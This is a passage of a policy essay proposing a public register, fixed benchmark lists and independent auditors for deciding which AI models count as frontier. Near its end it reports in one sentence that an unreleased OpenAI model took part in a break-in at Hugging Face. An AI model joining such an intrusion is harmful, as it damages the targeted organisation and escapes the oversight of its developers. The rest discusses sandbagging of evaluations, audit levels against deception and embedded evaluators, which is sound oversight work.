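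An outsider should draw up the list because a company's comparison can favor its own models even when the company hides nothing. On Anthropic's index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. But 机器之心 notes that Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. Three points is less than three months of progress at Epoch's rate, so the difference in settings might explain the whole gap.

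Epoch AI already does much of this work, and its index would be a natural starting point. The index would need a published version for each list, more tests of dangerous abilities, and funding that doesn't come from the developers it ranks.

Fixed benchmarks go out of date quickly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% would be suspicious, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

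The rule fixes the benchmarks for one year at a time. When the year ends, the checker runs the old and new tests on the same models so that Epoch's statistical method can place both sets of scores on one scale. If a test turns out to be faulty during the year, the checker can suspend it for everyone and give the reason, but a developer can't drop it on its own.

Critics of public benchmarks usually worry that developers will train on the questions. This would backfire on a developer trying to avoid frontier status, since a higher score makes a model more likely to qualify. But it would also inflate the scores on the list and so raise the standard for everyone else. The checker can limit this by keeping some questions private and comparing results on the public and private questions.

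The more serious risk is that a developer deliberately tests its model badly to avoid frontier status. One safeguard is to count any score the developer has published elsewhere. A developer that advertised 99% on a benchmark using its own harness could not then file a score of 63% from the standard harness as evidence that the model is below the frontier.

If developers had to report every run and the checker used the highest score, a developer that tested more often would look more capable by luck alone, as on Chatbot Arena. Developers would then test less. For general ability, the rule should fix the number of runs in advance and average their scores. For dangerous abilities, it should allow many attempts at each task and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds, because an attacker can also keep trying.

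Developers already have a template for reporting such details in STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025. It sets out what a model report should disclose about tests of dangerous abilities, and its first version covers chemical and biological tests. Reports should explain how the testers built and graded the test, how they drew out the model's abilities, and how the results affected the company's decision. The standard is voluntary and covers only the reports that companies publish, so it doesn't help with models that have no published report.

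### A register that includes the models left out

A developer would have to register any general-purpose model before its training passed 10^24 FLOP, whether or not it planned to release the model. That much compute cost about $1 million at the 2023 price that Anderljung and colleagues used. Like a clinical trial registration, the entry would record the planned tests, along with the comparison list in force at registration. The developer would later add the results and its verdict.

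Registering a model wouldn't permanently classify it as frontier, but leaving its entry incomplete would. If the developer filed no scores, the model would count as frontier, with all the duties that follow. A company that publishes nothing about a model usually escapes scrutiny under the current arrangements, but this default would make withholding information more burdensome than disclosing it.

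New York has begun something similar for companies. The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act* that large frontier developers can now register with the state. The state can use registration to see which companies to watch, but neither it nor the public can see which models those companies have decided not to treat as frontier. Adding a list of models would be a fairly small change.

Companies will object that a register gives away trade secrets, and some of the information is sensitive, so each entry would have a public part and a confidential part. The public would see the developer, the month training ended, the verdict, the condition that decided it and the reasons. Only the checker would see the total compute, the model's size and the full test results.

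The objection is weaker than it was a month ago. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures were worth it. Anthropic has now published losses and index scores for three unreleased models, which is more than the public part of an entry would contain. However, both companies chose what to reveal and when, and a legal duty would remove that choice.

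The security objection is stronger against publishing test contents than against publishing the register. The public entries would tell a spy little that is secret, only that a company has a better model than it sells. Detailed results from a hacking test could help an attacker, so those belong in the confidential part. The American government goes much further with its classified threshold, keeping the standard secret as well as the tasks.

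Screening would burden small developers most. A $50,000 screening bill is negligible for OpenAI but is 5% of the budget for a $1 million training run. The government could pay for the first round of tests for companies below a certain revenue, which would also give it results from a part of the industry it rarely sees. Exempting small developers altogether would be cheaper, but a small company can train a dangerous model by distilling someone else's.

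A register is of little use if the reasons in it are as thin as "not a frontier model." To get better reasons, Martino Lena (2026) proposes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the EU's AI Office keep a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where developers must make value judgements. Each developer would record its decision at each point and the principles behind it. One of her examples is OpenAI's choice to count refusals as successes. OpenAI could keep that choice under the proposal, but would have to present it as a judgement about which error is worse rather than as a technical detail.

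The taxonomy would fit the register well. A developer that judged a model non-frontier would have to state, under standard headings, which version it tested, how it treated refusals and how it read any ambiguous clause. Regulators could then spot a company whose choices always supported the same conclusion. On its own, though, the taxonomy would have the same weakness as the American law on reporting trial results, under which the public can see who is late but fines are rare.

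### Who checks, and what they can see

The developer would apply the rule first, to save time. The checker could then overturn the developer's decision, add a model that nobody had registered, and publish a model's status without the developer's consent. A developer that disagreed could appeal to a court. In Europe, the AI Office already has much of this authority, because it can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures.

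The hardest thing to verify is that no entry is missing. A company with 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second at 40% of capacity, can do about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day. A secret run of 10^25 FLOP would keep those chips busy for less than three days, or 0.8% of the year. Nobody could spot such a run in the company's annual totals. The checker would need the logs of individual training jobs, and company staff would have to be free to talk to the checker.

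Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit. At the first, roughly the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential material and assess the company as a whole. Only at the fourth could they rule out serious deception, and nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the third or fourth level. A first-level audit is enough to check a single entry in the register, but checking that the register is complete takes at least a second-level audit, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

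Some outsiders already have access of this kind. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes Anthropic's plan to let evaluators from several organisations verify figures such as how it divides its compute between uses, which is close to what a completeness check needs.

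OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

These terms would have to change before such evaluators could decide frontier status, so that a company could redact the evidence for a verdict but not the verdict or the condition that decided it. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. That is a good protection because it tells readers when they are taking a conclusion on trust. But Anthropic agreed to the access voluntarily and could presumably decline to renew it.

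A legal duty would also settle who chooses the auditor. In Illinois, large frontier developers will need annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to include audits and embedded evaluators (Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). But if companies choose and pay their own auditors, the lenient ones will get the most work. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. It would be simpler for the state to collect the fees and assign the auditor.

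### Three test cases

Suppose a company offers a new model only through its API, which lets programmers build the model into their own software. The company says the model isn't frontier because a stronger one is on the way, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. The model scores 80 in coding, 60 in science and 71 in mathematics, and the best model on the relevant list scores 65, 62 and 70. As in the earlier example, which used the same scores, the model is frontier on the average of all three tests but not if the developer leaves out coding.

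Under the proposed rule, the developer can't leave out coding, and the stronger model isn't on the list. The model's average of 70.3 is above 65.7, so it counts as frontier even if the company sells it only through an API. To be exempt on general ability, the company would have to show that the model's true coding score is below 66. Otherwise it must test the model for dangerous abilities and publish the results. The tests may well find nothing alarming. The company would then have spent some time and money, and others could see from the results that its confidence was justified.

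The second case is the distilled model with 30 billion parameters, which took 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is below every legal threshold but above the line for registration. If the developer generated the training text with its own large model, counting that compute too brings the total to about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model meets the compute condition. If the developer bought the text from another company, it can't calculate the total because it doesn't know how large the other model is. The checker could ask the seller for the model's size in confidence.

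Even without an answer, the small model still has to take the tests. Suppose it scores 35% on the virology troubleshooting test, for which OpenAI's indicative threshold is 31%. If the rule used the same threshold, the model would count as frontier, whatever its compute or general ability. Passing one test doesn't prove that a model could help a novice make a weapon, and the developer could use the deeper assessment to show that this one can't. But if the developer planned to let people download the model, that assessment would have to come before release, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

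A still smaller model, with 7 billion parameters and the same 15 trillion training tokens, would take only 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so its developer wouldn't have to register it. The checker could add it later, but only if somebody noticed what it could do. A lower registration threshold would include it, along with a great many models that no one has reason to worry about.

The third case comes from Anthropic's charts. Its strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's index, 6.9 points above its best released model. That gap is larger than the one between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and staff were already using the internal model. The disclosure about training compute covered released models, so outsiders can't tell whether this one crosses the American threshold.

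The proposed rule would cover an internal model, based on its general ability, before its developer first uses it. Waiting for a public launch would sometimes be too late, since an unreleased OpenAI model took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Internal models would stay off the comparison list, however, so they wouldn't affect whether Anthropic's public models count as frontier.

Testing before internal use would slow research, and companies would resist that more than any paperwork. According to 机器之心, Amodei has suggested that a company wait some days after a new frontier model finishes training before using it for research on more capable AI. The embedded evaluators could run the first tests during that wait, on a version that doesn't refuse requests, and tell the public that a frontier model existed without describing how Anthropic had built it.
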